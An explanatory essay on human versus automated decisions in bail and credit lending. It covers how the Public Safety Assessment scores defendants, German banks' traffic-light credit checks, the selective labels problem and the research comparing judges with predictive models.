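# Human judgment and automated decisions in bail and credit lending

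## How bail courts and lenders decide, and what a risk score adds

Bail and lending decisions both depend on a prediction about a person. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial has to estimate whether the defendant will return to court and stay out of further trouble. A lender has to estimate whether an applicant will repay. Many courts and banks now get these estimates from a statistical model, usually as a risk score, which is a number or category that represents the chance of a bad outcome. Some give the score to a person as advice, while others use a fixed rule based on the score to decide the clear cases. In principle, such a rule could decide every case.

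### A bail hearing

In August 2018 Keith White faced charges in Fayette County, Kentucky, for possession of cocaine and marijuana, two traffic violations and a gun offence. District Court Judge Megan Thornton set bail at $7,500. White could not pay and spent the next 83 days in jail before his trial (McKay, 2025, *Who decides?*, Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis).

Judges usually make bail decisions in a few minutes because caseloads are large. More than 10 million people are jailed after arrest each year in the United States, according to *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, 2021). The judge looks over the charges and the prior record, and may also hear from the prosecutor, the defence lawyer or a victim, or consider the defendant's job and housing. State law and local bail schedules, which list standard bail amounts by offence,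 limit the judge's choice.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues ran a randomised trial of a risk score in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the usual outcome is either a signature bond or cash bail (*Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, 2025). A signature bond lets the defendant go free without depositing any money, while cash bail requires the defendant to deposit a set sum first. Detention is a separate legal step in which the judge refuses release on any terms. US law reserves it for cases where no condition of release gives reasonable assurance against flight or serious crime.

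The type of bail a judge sets doesn't always determine who is released. Cash bail kept White in jail, while other defendants pay and leave. Some people with a signature bond stay in jail because immigration officers or another criminal justice agency has asked the jail to hold them. A judge can also attach conditions to release, such as check-ins, a curfew or electronic monitoring. McKay notes that people can lose their jobs because of even a few days in jail, and that people in jail are more likely to plead guilty.

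### A loan application

Banks decide on loan applications without a hearing. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), from the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin, describes this process in German banks, based on interviews with people who work in them. A front-desk employee takes the application and helps the customer avoid mistakes in the form. A credit bureau such as Schufa supplies a credit score, calculated from data such as income, existing debts and past repayment. The bank's own system uses that score in estimating the risk of default and assigns the application one of three colours.

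A green result means immediate approval, and a red one means immediate refusal. If the result is yellow, the file goes to a risk analyst, who reviews the finances individually and makes the final decision. Front-desk staff can see the scores but have no authority to change a green or red result, although they can sometimes refer an unusual case to a colleague. One adviser recalled a couple on parental leave to whom he would never have expected the bank to offer a mortgage. A caseworker found their situation understandable and told him to process the application by hand.

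A lender can approve or refuse a loan, offer a smaller one than the applicant asked for, or charge a higher interest rate. The higher rate compensates the lender for accepting risk. Courts have no good equivalent, because they typically keep bail money only if the defendant fails to appear.

### How a record becomes a score

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a widely used pretrial instrument in the United States, and its scoring formula is public. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation developed it in 2013. *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment* reports 1,515,051 cases from nine datasets and 960 candidate risk factors. The research team kept the 746,525 cases in which the defendant was released at some point before trial, and selected the nine factors that best predicted pretrial misconduct. According to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a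 review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, the weights appear to come from logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, and to have been rounded to whole numbers.

The PSA predicts three things separately. Failure to appear means a missed hearing to which the court responds with a warrant or something similar. New criminal arrest means any arrest during release, even by citation, and the third outcome is the same thing for a violent offence. Both are counts of arrests, which is not quite the same as counts of crimes. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), from the national initiative that supports courts in using the tool, sets out the points:

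| Factor | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 22 or younger at arrest | – | 2 | – |
| Current offence is violent | – | – | 2 |
| Current offence is violent and age is 20 or younger | – | – | 1 more |
| Another charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior conviction of either kind | 1 | – | 1 |
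| Prior violent convictions | – | 1 for one or two, 2 for more | 1 for one or two, 2 for more |
| Failures to appear in past two years | 2 for one, 4 for more | 1 for one, 2 for more | – |
| Older failure to appear | 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |

The first two totals are then converted to scores from 1 to 6, where 6 is the highest risk. The third becomes a yes-or-no "violence flag", which is set to yes at four or more points out of a possible seven.

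In an invented example, police arrest a 22-year-old man for shoplifting. He has another charge pending, one earlier misdemeanour conviction and one missed court date last year. For failure to appear, he gets 1 point for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 2 for the missed date, and the total of 4 converts to a score of 4. For new arrest, he gets 2 points for his age, 3 for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 1 for the missed date, and the total of 7 converts to a score of 5. He also has two points towards the violence flag, too few to trigger it. A 23-year-old man with the same record would not get the two points for age, so his new-arrest score would be 4. The assessment does not use race, gender, employment or address. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids staff to calculate the scores by hand or to combine the two scores and the flag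 into one.

It is easy to overestimate the risk that a score of 6 indicates. Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025), in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, checked the PSA against 10,872 felony cases from two judicial districts in New Mexico. Among people with a failure-to-appear score of 1, 90% made their court appearances, compared with 48.5% of those with a score of 6. On the new-arrest scale, the share who were not arrested again fell from 92% in the lowest category to about 60% in the highest. The scores do distinguish higher-risk people from lower-risk people, but most people in the highest new-arrest category were not arrested again.

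Judges also make predictions, but from partly different information. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write the model's prediction as f(X), where X is the recorded data, and the judge's as g(X, U, ε). U is what the judge can observe but the data don't include, such as remorse or a gang tattoo. The last term, ε, is noise, such as fatigue or the chance impression a defendant's manner makes. A score therefore uses the record more consistently, but it leaves out both U and ε. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much U helps a judge who has a few minutes per case.

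### How a score becomes a recommendation

Local policymakers write a separate rule that turns PSA scores into a recommendation for the judge. In Dane County, a formula combined the three scores with other information, such as the county's resources, to produce a recommendation of either cash bail or a signature bond. In New Orleans, staff used a grid to convert the two scaled scores into one of five risk levels, went up a level if there was a violence flag, and then looked up the release and supervision advice for that level. Severson and colleagues point out that the same scores can lead to different release conditions in different places.

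The PSA's sponsors have changed their minds about this second step. Since 2018 they have promoted a "release conditions matrix", which matches scores to levels of support and supervision and is used only after a judge has decided to release someone. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Responsible Use of the PSA* says that courts should not include detention or money bail in any matrix. By that standard, the Dane County formula should not recommend cash bail, which is one of its two possible recommendations.

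The role of charges in these rules is contentious. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* gives the example of a person with no criminal history who is charged with first-degree violence and will score very low. Many jurisdictions add guidance for serious charges to address such cases. In their advice on responsible use, the sponsors reject any automatic increase and leave the decision to the judge in each case.

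Credit scoring involves the same two steps. A model estimates an applicant's chance of default, and the lender chooses a cut-off. If a bank refuses everyone above 8%, an applicant at 9% is turned down. If the bank raises the cut-off to 10%, the same applicant gets the loan, though the forecast has not changed. A bank can also use two cut-offs, as in the German traffic light, for example by approving applicants below 5%, refusing those above 12% and sending the rest to an analyst. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of cut-off normative rather than empirical, since it trades one kind of mistake against another.

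The tools used in bail and lending are simpler than the word "AI" suggests. HIIG found mostly rigid if-then rules in creditworthiness checks, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that most criminal risk tools in use are based on classical statistics.

### Two kinds of mistake, one of them mostly invisible

In this field "positive" means that the decision went against the person, as a positive medical test is bad news for the patient. A false positive is an adverse decision (detention, cash bail, refusal of credit) on someone who would have complied or repaid. A false negative is a favourable decision on someone who then misses court, gets arrested again or defaults. Here are 100 invented cases, which can stand for defendants or for loan applicants:

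| | Would comply or repay | Would miss court, be rearrested or default |
|---|---|---|
| **Favourable decision** (release, loan) | 60 true negatives | 10 false negatives |
| **Adverse decision** (detention, cash bail, refusal) | 18 false positives | 12 true positives |

The decision-maker got 28 of the 100 cases wrong, but no real court or bank could work that out from its files. The files would show 70 favourable decisions, 10 of which ended badly. They would not show how the other 30 people would have behaved if given bail or a loan, because nobody released them or lent to them. We know the split of 18 and 12 only because the cases are invented, and a split of 28 and 2 would leave the same records. Earlier decisions determine whose outcomes can be observed, which researchers call the selective labels problem.

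Some defendants pay cash bail and go free, so the court sees how they behave, but only with money at stake. The table requires how they would have behaved on a signature bond.

McKay points out that a judge's mistake is visible when a released defendant disappears, as is a loan officer's when a borrower stops paying. The opposite mistake, detaining someone who would have returned or refusing someone who would have repaid, goes unseen, which may push both towards harshness. These unseen outcomes also affect the models. The PSA's developers could learn only from defendants who were released, about half of the cases they had gathered, and the New Mexico check also left out people who stayed in custody throughout. Ben-Michael and colleagues found a partial solution. If chance determines which cases come to the judge with a score, researchers can estimate the difference in error rates between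 judges with and without the score, though they can't determine either rate by itself.

A common measure of risk scores is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen person who goes on to fail has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect ranking. *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 11 studies of six pretrial tools and found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. Individual results can be lower. An earlier study of the PSA in Bernalillo County, New Mexico, which Severson and colleagues cite, found an AUC of 0.64 for missed court dates and for new crime, but 0.57 for violent crime.

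### Four ways to share the decision

In the simplest arrangement, a person decides from the file without a risk score. Places with few staff still work this way. The UNC Criminal Justice Innovation Lab's *Pretrial Risk Assessments in North Carolina* identified six counties with no pretrial services and no risk tool. *Jurisdictional Resource Factors Influencing Adoption and Implementation of the Public Safety Assessment* reports a consistent pattern from interviews in seven US counties, which suggested that places with an existing pretrial programme adopt the assessment more readily.

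In an advised decision, a person sees the score, or a recommendation based on it, and makes the final decision. Departing from the recommendation is called an override. Scores and recommendations can be introduced at different times. Kentucky has scored defendants since 1976, but its legislature did not recommend release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk until June 2011.

Case division lets a rule decide some cases and sends the rest to a person. The German traffic light works this way, and so does bail in Kentucky today. Slides from the Kentucky Court of Justice (2026) show staff assessing defendants within 24 hours of booking. Those who qualify go free under a standing order of the state's Supreme Court, and the others go before a judge. The scheme covers only low- and moderate-risk people charged with nonviolent, nonsexual misdemeanours or certain lesser felonies,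 according to the Kentucky Court of Justice's *Pretrial Services* page. It has been mandatory statewide since January 2017, according to the Kentucky Court of Justice's *Pretrial Release Outcomes FY 2023-2024 Statewide*. Kentucky's rule can only release people, whereas a red light at the German bank refuses a customer without involving an analyst.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that in practice a human adjudicator makes the final decision in US bail courts, with or without a tool. Kentucky's protocol is an exception only in that it allows release without a human decision. US bail courts are therefore not fully automated, which would mean that the model's output is the decision in every case.

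Estimates differ on how many US courts use a risk assessment tool. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Pretrial Assessment Research Summary* (2023) cites a 2019 survey that found tools in nearly two thirds of jurisdictions. The Appeal's *New Data Suggests Risk Assessment Tools Have Little Impact on Pretrial Incarceration* puts the share at about one third of counties. The higher figure covers only the counties surveyed, which may explain part of the gap, and both figures are several years old. More recent evidence from individual states points to growth. New Mexico, for example, began using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in one county in 2017 and had it in 12 of its 13 judicial districts by December 2025. In US courts that use a tool, a person normally makes the decision with the tool's output as advice.

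The evidence on lending is weaker. HIIG treats rule-based automation as standard in the German banks it studied, with people handling the unclear cases, but doesn't report what share of applications gets each colour. A credit risk manager told the HIIG researchers that humans ultimately decide, which is hard to reconcile with an instant red light unless he had a different kind of loan in mind. On lenders in general, McKay says only that employees "often" make the final decision after a model has predicted default and the firm has recommended a refusal. Neither source separates consumer loans from mortgages or small-business credit, so neither is evidence of how far automation has gone in each of these US markets.

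## Four answers to the question of who should decide

Researchers, lawyers and campaigners give four main answers to who should decide. Some would let the model decide, some would let it advise a person, and some would divide the cases between the two. Others think that the choice between a model and a person is the wrong thing to argue about. The same writer can appear under more than one answer, because someone can think that models predict well and still want a judge to make the final decision.

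### Let the model decide

The case for full automation starts from the failings of the people now in charge. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, describe American judges as inconsistent, often mistaken in their predictions and discriminatory in their effects. Two judges can treat the same kind of defendant very differently, and one judge can decide differently from day to day. Among the research they cite is a finding that judges in Louisiana gave longer sentences after upset defeats of the state university's football team. The argument then runs as follows:

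1. The law asks bail judges to weigh the risk of flight or new crime, and a lender mainly wants to know whether an applicant will repay, so a better forecast makes for a better decision.
2. A model trained on many past cases can forecast more accurately than a person, and it gives the same answer whenever it gets the same facts.
3. Anyone with access to a model can test it for errors and bias and then correct it, which is much harder to do with a person.

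The conclusion is that the model's output should be the decision.

The third premise matters because models do go wrong. The economists Ludwig and Mullainathan say that many tools in criminal justice have turned out no more accurate than the judges they were meant to help, and that some have done harm. They blame the way the tools were built. A tool may predict one outcome when the judge cares about several, a problem they call omitted payoff bias. Its builders may ignore the selective labels problem, or forget that a judge will still make the decision. Courts often buy tools from outside vendors and can't tell a good one from a bad one. No regulator requires the kind of trials before use that the US Food and Drug Administration requires for new drugs.

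They think such faults can be repaired, and give an invented example in which half of all arrests of minority residents in a city are false, while no arrests of white residents are. A model without access to race has to treat every past arrest as equally strong evidence about the future. A model with access to race can learn that an arrest is weaker evidence about a minority resident, and lower that person's estimated risk. Discrimination law, which legislators wrote with human prejudice in mind, currently forbids some such repairs.

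In November 2019, New York City replaced its 2003 bail tool with one that a research centre linked to Ludwig and Mullainathan helped build. The old tool recommended release for 32% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants, while the new one recommended it for 83.9% and 83.5%. Part of the increase comes from the cut-offs, which the city chose after estimating how many more people it could release without more missed court dates. Judges still made the final decisions, which produced a gap of 3 percentage points in favour of white defendants despite the nearly equal recommendations.

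The New York case shows that people can repair a model when they have the data and the city's cooperation. Ludwig and Mullainathan themselves say that most builders and buyers lack the information or the motive to do so. The third premise is therefore true of well-regulated models, but less true of many tools that courts have bought.

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, defends machine decisions in terms of rights. European law gives people a qualified right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Huq examines the possible reasons for such a right and finds that none supports it in general.

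One reason to want a human to decide is accuracy, but Huq answers that a model will often make fewer errors in total than a person doing the same task. He takes seriously the worry that the model's errors may fall more heavily on one racial group, but thinks that people can spread errors just as unfairly and make more of them. Another reason is that nobody can see inside a model. Huq points out that nobody can see inside another person's mind either, and that courts manage with testimony, records and experts. People may also want to take part in decisions about themselves. Huq doubts that the law gives this wish much weight, since the right to counsel mostly protects a defendant's choice of who will speak for him.

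He also argues that no decision is purely a machine's, because people choose the type of model and the data it learns from, and others maintain it afterwards. A right to a human decision can therefore only mean a right to have a person involved after the model has classified someone. He suggests replacing it with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court. Statisticians use "calibrated" in a narrower sense, to mean that about 20% of the people with a predicted risk of 20% go on to fail. Huq's standard also covers sound training data, ordinary industry standards of performance, and respect for due process, privacy and equality. It would entitle a defendant with a faulty score to a better score, whereas a right to a human decision would entitle him to a judge, who might make a worse decision.

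An obvious objection to automating bail decisions is that a forecast doesn't settle them. Even if a model correctly puts a defendant's chance of missing court at 30%, someone still has to decide whether that risk justifies jailing a person whom no court has convicted. A supporter of automation can reply that judges already make this choice case by case, usually without stating it, and that a legislature could instead set the cut-off in public. This reply is good for considerations that lawmakers can foresee and write down, but weak for others. Huq would keep machines out of decisions that involve ethical judgment or have no measurable outcome to predict. He counts bail among the tasks that suit a model, but his opponents would dispute this on the ground that bail decisions involve ethical judgment.

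Many researchers whose findings favour models don't propose removing judges. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite work by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues as evidence that models predict better than judges, but they reject the goal of getting judges to follow a model as often as possible. They write that a judge may have information the model lacks, and that few people would welcome being replaced in this way. Huq mentions writers who have considered automating adjudication altogether, and objects that the most sophisticated proposal assumes the law has a single goal. His own argument covers only decisions by the state, so it doesn't directly support automated lending.

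### Let the model advise

Supporters of advised decisions accept that a model can forecast well but deny that this is enough. One of their premises is that the human decision-maker has information the model lacks. Ludwig and Mullainathan distinguish the model's "longer" data, which covers far more past cases, from the judge's "wider" data, which may include more kinds of fact about the current case. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's (2023) book on fairness and machine learning, gives an example from an automated system that decided who qualified for a state-provided caregiver. The form asked about foot problems, and an assessor recorded that one person had none because that person was an amputee. A human decision-maker who saw the person would have known how to interpret the answer.

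A second premise is that the decision has aims other than prediction. Two defendants with the same score may lose very different things from a week in jail, and a judge can consider those losses even though no one trained the model to predict them.

The third is that a person can give reasons and answer for them. A loan applicant can tell an officer that her credit file contains an error, but an online application may have no place for the correction. Huq's point about other minds seems to count against this, since an officer's stated reasons may not be the real ones. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan quote the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, who says that institutions require reasons precisely because human decision makers are inscrutable and prone to bias. An appeal court or a supervisor can check stated reasons, even if they are a poor record of the decision maker's thinking.

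If all three premises hold, the sensible arrangement is to show the person the forecast and let them decide. Courts have found this arrangement attractive. In *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about a risk score in sentencing, the Wisconsin Supreme Court reasoned that the tool gave the judge "more complete information".

Solove and Matsumi, in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2024), doubt both this argument and the one for full automation. The second, which they call the "Awful Human Argument," is that people decide badly, so machines will decide better. They object that people and machines don't do the same job. A model works with what an institution can count, so giving it a decision changes what the decision is about. For example, it can estimate whether someone will reoffend, but not how much reoffending should matter to a sentence. They also see some good in inconsistency. When judges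 differ, one judge's bias doesn't reach everyone, as a model's would, and the differences may reflect real disagreement in society about what is fair.

Solove and Matsumi question what they call the "Better Together Argument", the hope that a person and a model will decide better than a person alone. Its premise is that more information can only help. They answer that a score also changes how the person thinks. People may trust it too much, give extra weight to the factors it emphasises, or depart from it in the wrong cases. A judge who departs from a score may also have to defend that choice to others, so agreeing is easier. They draw here on Ben Green, who sees a tension between the consistency that institutions want from algorithms and the discretion they want from people. Solove and Matsumi conclude that nobody yet has a workable blueprint for combining the two.

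Some of this applies less to bail than to sentencing and college admissions, from which Solove and Matsumi take many of their examples. A criminal sentence can depend on remorse, culpability and a theory of punishment. Ludwig and Mullainathan point out that the law gives pretrial decisions a narrower purpose, which makes them better suited to forecasting. A lender's purpose is arguably narrower still, although Solove and Matsumi include credit scoring among the decisions where values besides accuracy matter.

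Ludwig and Mullainathan's doubts about combining people and models apply to both bail and lending. They describe two scenarios. In the first, a judge sees facts that the model lacks and reads them correctly, so every time she overrides the model she corrects a mistake. In the second, she misreads the same facts, so the model is right whenever the two disagree, even though she knows more. Extra information helps only someone who can interpret it, so the first premise of the case for advice doesn't establish that overrides help.

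Supporters can reply that a court can teach judges where their judgment adds something and design the display accordingly. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite an example from medicine, where one team presented an algorithm's results to radiologists in a form they already knew how to read, and diagnoses improved. Supporters can also say that they would accept some extra errors in return for a decision maker whom the defendant can question. This second reply requires the judge to really make the decision, but not to be more accurate than the algorithm.

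### Divide the cases

The argument for case division is easiest to follow with numbers. In this invented caseload of 100 people, 70 cases are routine and 30 are unusual in some way, and all errors count the same:

| Who decides | Errors in 70 routine cases | Errors in 30 unusual cases | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model decides all | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| A person decides all | 14 | 8 | 22 |
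| The model decides routine cases, a person the rest | 10 | 8 | 18 |

Neither the model nor the person does better overall, but dividing the cases between them removes four errors. The model does better when the past is a good guide, and the person does better when something about the case is unusual. If the court or bank can tell the two groups of cases apart beforehand, it should send each group to whichever decides it better. Dividing the cases also saves time, which a judge could spend on the hard ones.

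This view can draw on the writers already mentioned. Huq's two limits amount to a list of decisions to keep away from machines. Solove and Matsumi, despite their doubts, conclude that some occasions call for a standardised decision and others for a wise and creative one. Ludwig and Mullainathan's "override problem" is the question of when a person should follow the model. Case division would answer part of that question in advance, with a rule, instead of leaving it to each judge.

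A real court or bank wouldn't have the error counts in the example's table, because of selective labels. The table also treats all errors as equally serious, and weighting them differently can change which cases should go to a person.

An automatic rule can sort cases only by what is in the record, and some cases are unusual because of a fact the record leaves out. The amputee's form showed no foot problems, so a rule that relied on it would have treated the case as routine. The people who most need a human decision may therefore be among those whom the rule sends to the model.

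One reply is to let the person concerned ask for a review, so that the sorting does not rest on the record alone. Another is to let the model make only favourable decisions, as Kentucky's standing order does. A missing fact can then lead to the release of someone a judge would have held, but not to a detention that no judge considered. Applicants at the German banks have less of this protection because the system there can also refuse them.

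### Reject the choice as posed

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan object to comparing a model with a person's mind. Lenders, employers and universities seldom let one employee decide about applicants at their own discretion. They have written rules, separate roles and procedures for challenging decisions, partly because individuals are inconsistent. When such an organisation adopts a model, the model mostly replaces those rules. People's inability to explain their own thinking doesn't excuse an unexplained model, because a bank always had to justify its lending rules, even if its employees couldn't explain themselves.

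They borrow Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman's distinction between decisions that are arbitrary because officials apply a rule haphazardly and decisions that are arbitrary because there was never a good reason for the rule. A coach who always picks runners by the colour of their sneakers is consistent but still arbitrary. Automation addresses haphazard application, but it can apply a pointless rule as consistently as a good one.

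How much justification is missing depends on what the organisation automates. It may turn existing rules into software, as in German banks' if-then credit checks. Programmers can then introduce errors or settle questions that the rules left open. The organisation may instead train a model to imitate past human decisions, which can preserve old prejudices while appearing objective. Or it may choose an outcome to predict and let the data determine which facts count and by how much, which Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan call predictive optimization.

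The Public Safety Assessment belongs to this last type, since its developers used data to choose the factors. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan note that people can apply such a rule by hand. A judge who has the final say may therefore still be using a rule derived from data, and giving the judge the final say does not justify that rule.

They list several things that a decision maker should be able to justify. The outcome that the model predicts has to be a good proxy for the real goal. Arrests are a doubtful proxy for crime, since police miss many crimes and may be selective about whom they arrest. The model also has to be accurate enough, though they admit that nobody knows where to set the threshold. People should have some way to change the result. The assessment adds points for youth, which is hard to reconcile with this requirement because defendants can't change their age.

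A decision maker may also need to ask what caused a predictive fact. Many US states limit how car insurers can use misfortunes such as a death in the family, even where these help to predict claims. By the same reasoning, a lender would distinguish a borrower who missed payments after a bereavement from one who simply didn't pay. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan don't oppose all automation, and they see little need for such justification in detecting credit card fraud, where the bank bears most of the cost of a mistake.

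This argument fits lending better than bail, because banks are bureaucracies, whereas a bail judge decides alone. Bail schedules and release matrices are rules too, and a county that adopts a risk score applies one formula to everybody, but a bail judge still has far more freedom than a bank's front-desk employee. The comparison with an individual mind therefore remains relevant in bail.

Some bail reformers go further and would drop risk scores altogether. The Pretrial Justice Institute, a US organisation that works to reduce the number of unconvicted people in jail, supported the tools for years. It withdrew its support on 7 February 2020, in its *Updated Position on Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools*. The Institute argued that police and court records reflect structural racism, and that tools built on those records perpetuate it and so cannot be part of a fair pretrial system. According to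 The Appeal's *Criminal Justice Group Drops Support for Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools*, the statement applied to every tool, "regardless of their science, brand, or age". The Institute added in a later report, *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessments*, that the tools don't accurately predict how people behave after release.

*Civil Rights and Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2019) makes a more cautious case for doing without the tools. It accepts that there was no evidence of harm to public safety, but finds it unclear whether the tools usually bring large and lasting reductions in jailing. It argues that courts do not need risk scores because other well-supported reforms can reduce jailing without them. Where a court uses a tool anyway, the paper favours strict limits on its role.

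Desmarais and colleagues replied to the Institute's reversal with an open letter, which grew into their article answering the charges that the tools are inaccurate, racially biased and liable to increase detention. The National Association of Pretrial Services Agencies (NAPSA) also continued to recommend risk assessment that month. NAPSA (2020) valued the tools partly because they help people discuss bias in local bail decisions and how to reduce it. New York shows how that might work, since the tool's recommendations were almost equal across racial groups, which makes the racial gap in actual releases easier to see.

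The Institute's argument also leaves a difficulty unresolved, because a judge without a score still reads the arrest record, with whatever bias the police put into it. Dropping the tool does most good if the court also stops relying on individual forecasts, for example by releasing everyone charged with certain offences. This is more feasible in some places than in others. The joint statement *Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2019) says the tools can help some jurisdictions replace detention based on wealth, while others may reach a fairer system without them. It would leave the choice to local defence lawyers and the communities affected.

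### Where the answers part

The first disagreement is about whether people or models predict better, which is a question of fact. The argument for full automation depends on the model predicting better across the whole caseload, whereas the argument for case division depends only on it predicting better in some group that a rule can identify. Missing outcomes make this hard to test. Researchers, among them Kleinberg and Ashesh Rambachan, have tried to work around this by comparing strict and lenient judges.

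The case for giving judges a score as advice depends on their giving it some weight without always following it. Whether they do is a separate, factual question. If they ignore the score, it changes little, and if they always follow it, the decision is in effect fully automated.

The case for letting judges override a model's recommendation also depends on their overrides being good ones. Evidence that judges mostly misread the extra facts they see would be a reason to give them fewer cases or less freedom to depart from the recommendation. Evidence that they usually read those facts correctly would be a reason against full automation, even if the model had the better overall record.

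People can agree about all of this and still disagree about how bad each error is. Someone who thinks it much worse to jail a harmless defendant than to release one who misses court will choose a different cut-off, and perhaps a different division of cases, from someone who thinks the reverse. Researchers can measure how often each error happens and some of the harm that follows, but weighing a defendant's liberty against a victim's safety requires a value judgment.

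Critics who reject the choice between human judgment and automated decisions also ask how much of a decision a prediction can settle. Part of that question is factual, because a decision can change the behaviour that the model predicts, as when someone loses a job because they were jailed. The rest concerns what people owe one another, such as whether a lender should count a bereavement against a borrower.

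The four answers give people different roles, and the law may not permit all of them. Under full automation, no one judges the individual case. If the system only advises, someone must have the authority to change the result. If cases are divided between people and the system, only some cases need such a person. A legal duty to involve a human would rule out full automation, but it would protect the defendant or borrower only if that human had the time, information and power to reach a different decision.

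## Whether models predict better than judges and loan officers

Any comparison of a model with a judge has to deal with the fact that researchers can't observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. This is called the selective labels problem, and simple ways of filling in the missing outcomes tend to make the model look better than it is. Suppose two men have identical records, but the judge releases only the one whose employer came to court to vouch for him. A researcher who sees only the records may assume that the jailed man would have behaved like the released one. If the employer's support was a sign of lower risk, that assumption understates the jailed man's risk and overrates a model that would have released him.

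Some researchers accept this weakness. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges in Virginia had always followed a sentencing tool. They assumed that people in custody would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the simulation tentative. For bail, comparing strict and lenient judges is a better method.

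### Strict and lenient judges in New York

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg and colleagues, including Lakkaraju, Ludwig and Mullainathan, studied bail in New York City, where defendants are assigned to judges almost at random. Their model used gradient boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each tree corrects errors made by the earlier ones. This technique is more elaborate than the PSA's table of points. They measured "crime" mainly as failure to appear, so most of the reported reduction in crime is a reduction in missed court dates.

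The method is easiest to follow with invented numbers:

1. A lenient judge and a strict judge each hear 1,000 cases. Because chance assigned the cases, the two groups of defendants are alike on average, even in ways that no file records.
2. The lenient judge releases 900 people, of whom 180 miss court. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 140 miss court.
3. The researchers take the lenient judge's 900 and have the model pick out the 100 with the highest predicted risk. The files show how all 900 behaved, so the researchers can simply look up these 100. Suppose 55 of them missed court.
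4. If the court had jailed those 100 as well, 800 people would have gone free and 125 of them would have missed court.

| Who decides | Released | Missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 900 of 1,000 | 180 |
| Strict judge | 800 of 1,000 | 140 |
| Lenient judge, then the model jails 100 more | 800 of 1,000 | 125 |

In the last two rows, the same number of people are jailed, but the model's choices lead to 15 fewer missed court dates. The researchers didn't have to guess how anyone would have behaved, because the lenient judge had released every person the model chose to jail.

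This comparison can only test a model that adds people to those a lenient judge has already jailed. The lenient judge had jailed 100 people before the model began, so the method compares a strict judge with a lenient judge plus a model. It can't show what would happen if the model released someone whom even the most lenient judge would have jailed. For those defendants, Kleinberg and colleagues ran the simulation under several assumptions about how much facts that judges see but the data omit had influenced the decision to jail them.

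In one simulation, the model cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate. The court could instead cut the jailing rate by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime, or combine the two with a smaller reduction in each. The simulation assumes that everyone follows the model's decisions. A court that gave judges the predictions as advice would achieve these reductions only if the judges acted on them.

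The near-random assignment of cases to judges can help improve a model as well as test it. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) used the assignment of New York's bail judges to correct for the missing outcomes of jailed defendants, and their predictions became more accurate. Their main purpose was to remove discrimination, which they trace to cases where people who would behave the same way have systematically different records. They measured those differences and removed them from the model's inputs, and the resulting model was fairer as well as more accurate.

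### Where the judges went wrong

The New York judges had the most trouble with the riskiest defendants. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the judges released people with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as people with a predicted risk of 48%. Strict judges jailed extra people from every level of predicted risk. If they simply had a lower tolerance for risk, they would have jailed the same people as lenient judges plus the next riskiest group. Because strict judges also jailed low-risk defendants, their strictness protected the public less than it could have.

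Many of the errors were related to how serious the current charge was. Judges tended to release high-risk people when the new charge was minor, and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when it was serious. For example, someone who has missed several hearings may seem low-risk because the new arrest is for a petty offence. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has suggested that judges overweight the current charge because it comes to mind most easily, though Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe this as speculation.

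Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict what the judges would decide, without giving it data on how defendants behaved afterwards. It did better at reducing crime than the judges whose decisions it had learned from. The model could learn only the part of a judge's behaviour that depends on recorded facts, so it left out everything else, including the useful things a judge notices in the courtroom and the effects of fatigue or a defendant's manner. If leaving all of that out improves the results, then on balance it was doing harm. The finding concerns judges taken together, so some may still have read the courtroom well.

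Older research suggests that judges use fewer facts than they think. Ebbesen and Konecni found in 1975 that judges who said they weighed many factors in setting bail relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In a 2001 experiment by Dhami and Ayton, a rule with only two factors best described the bail decisions of 75.5% of participants, and Dhami later found the same pattern in the records of two British courts. A short rule may still be a good one. The PSA is a short rule, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find mixed evidence that modern machine learning predicts crime better than older methods. They suggest that elaborate models have little information to use, since a criminal record contains only a handful of relevant facts.

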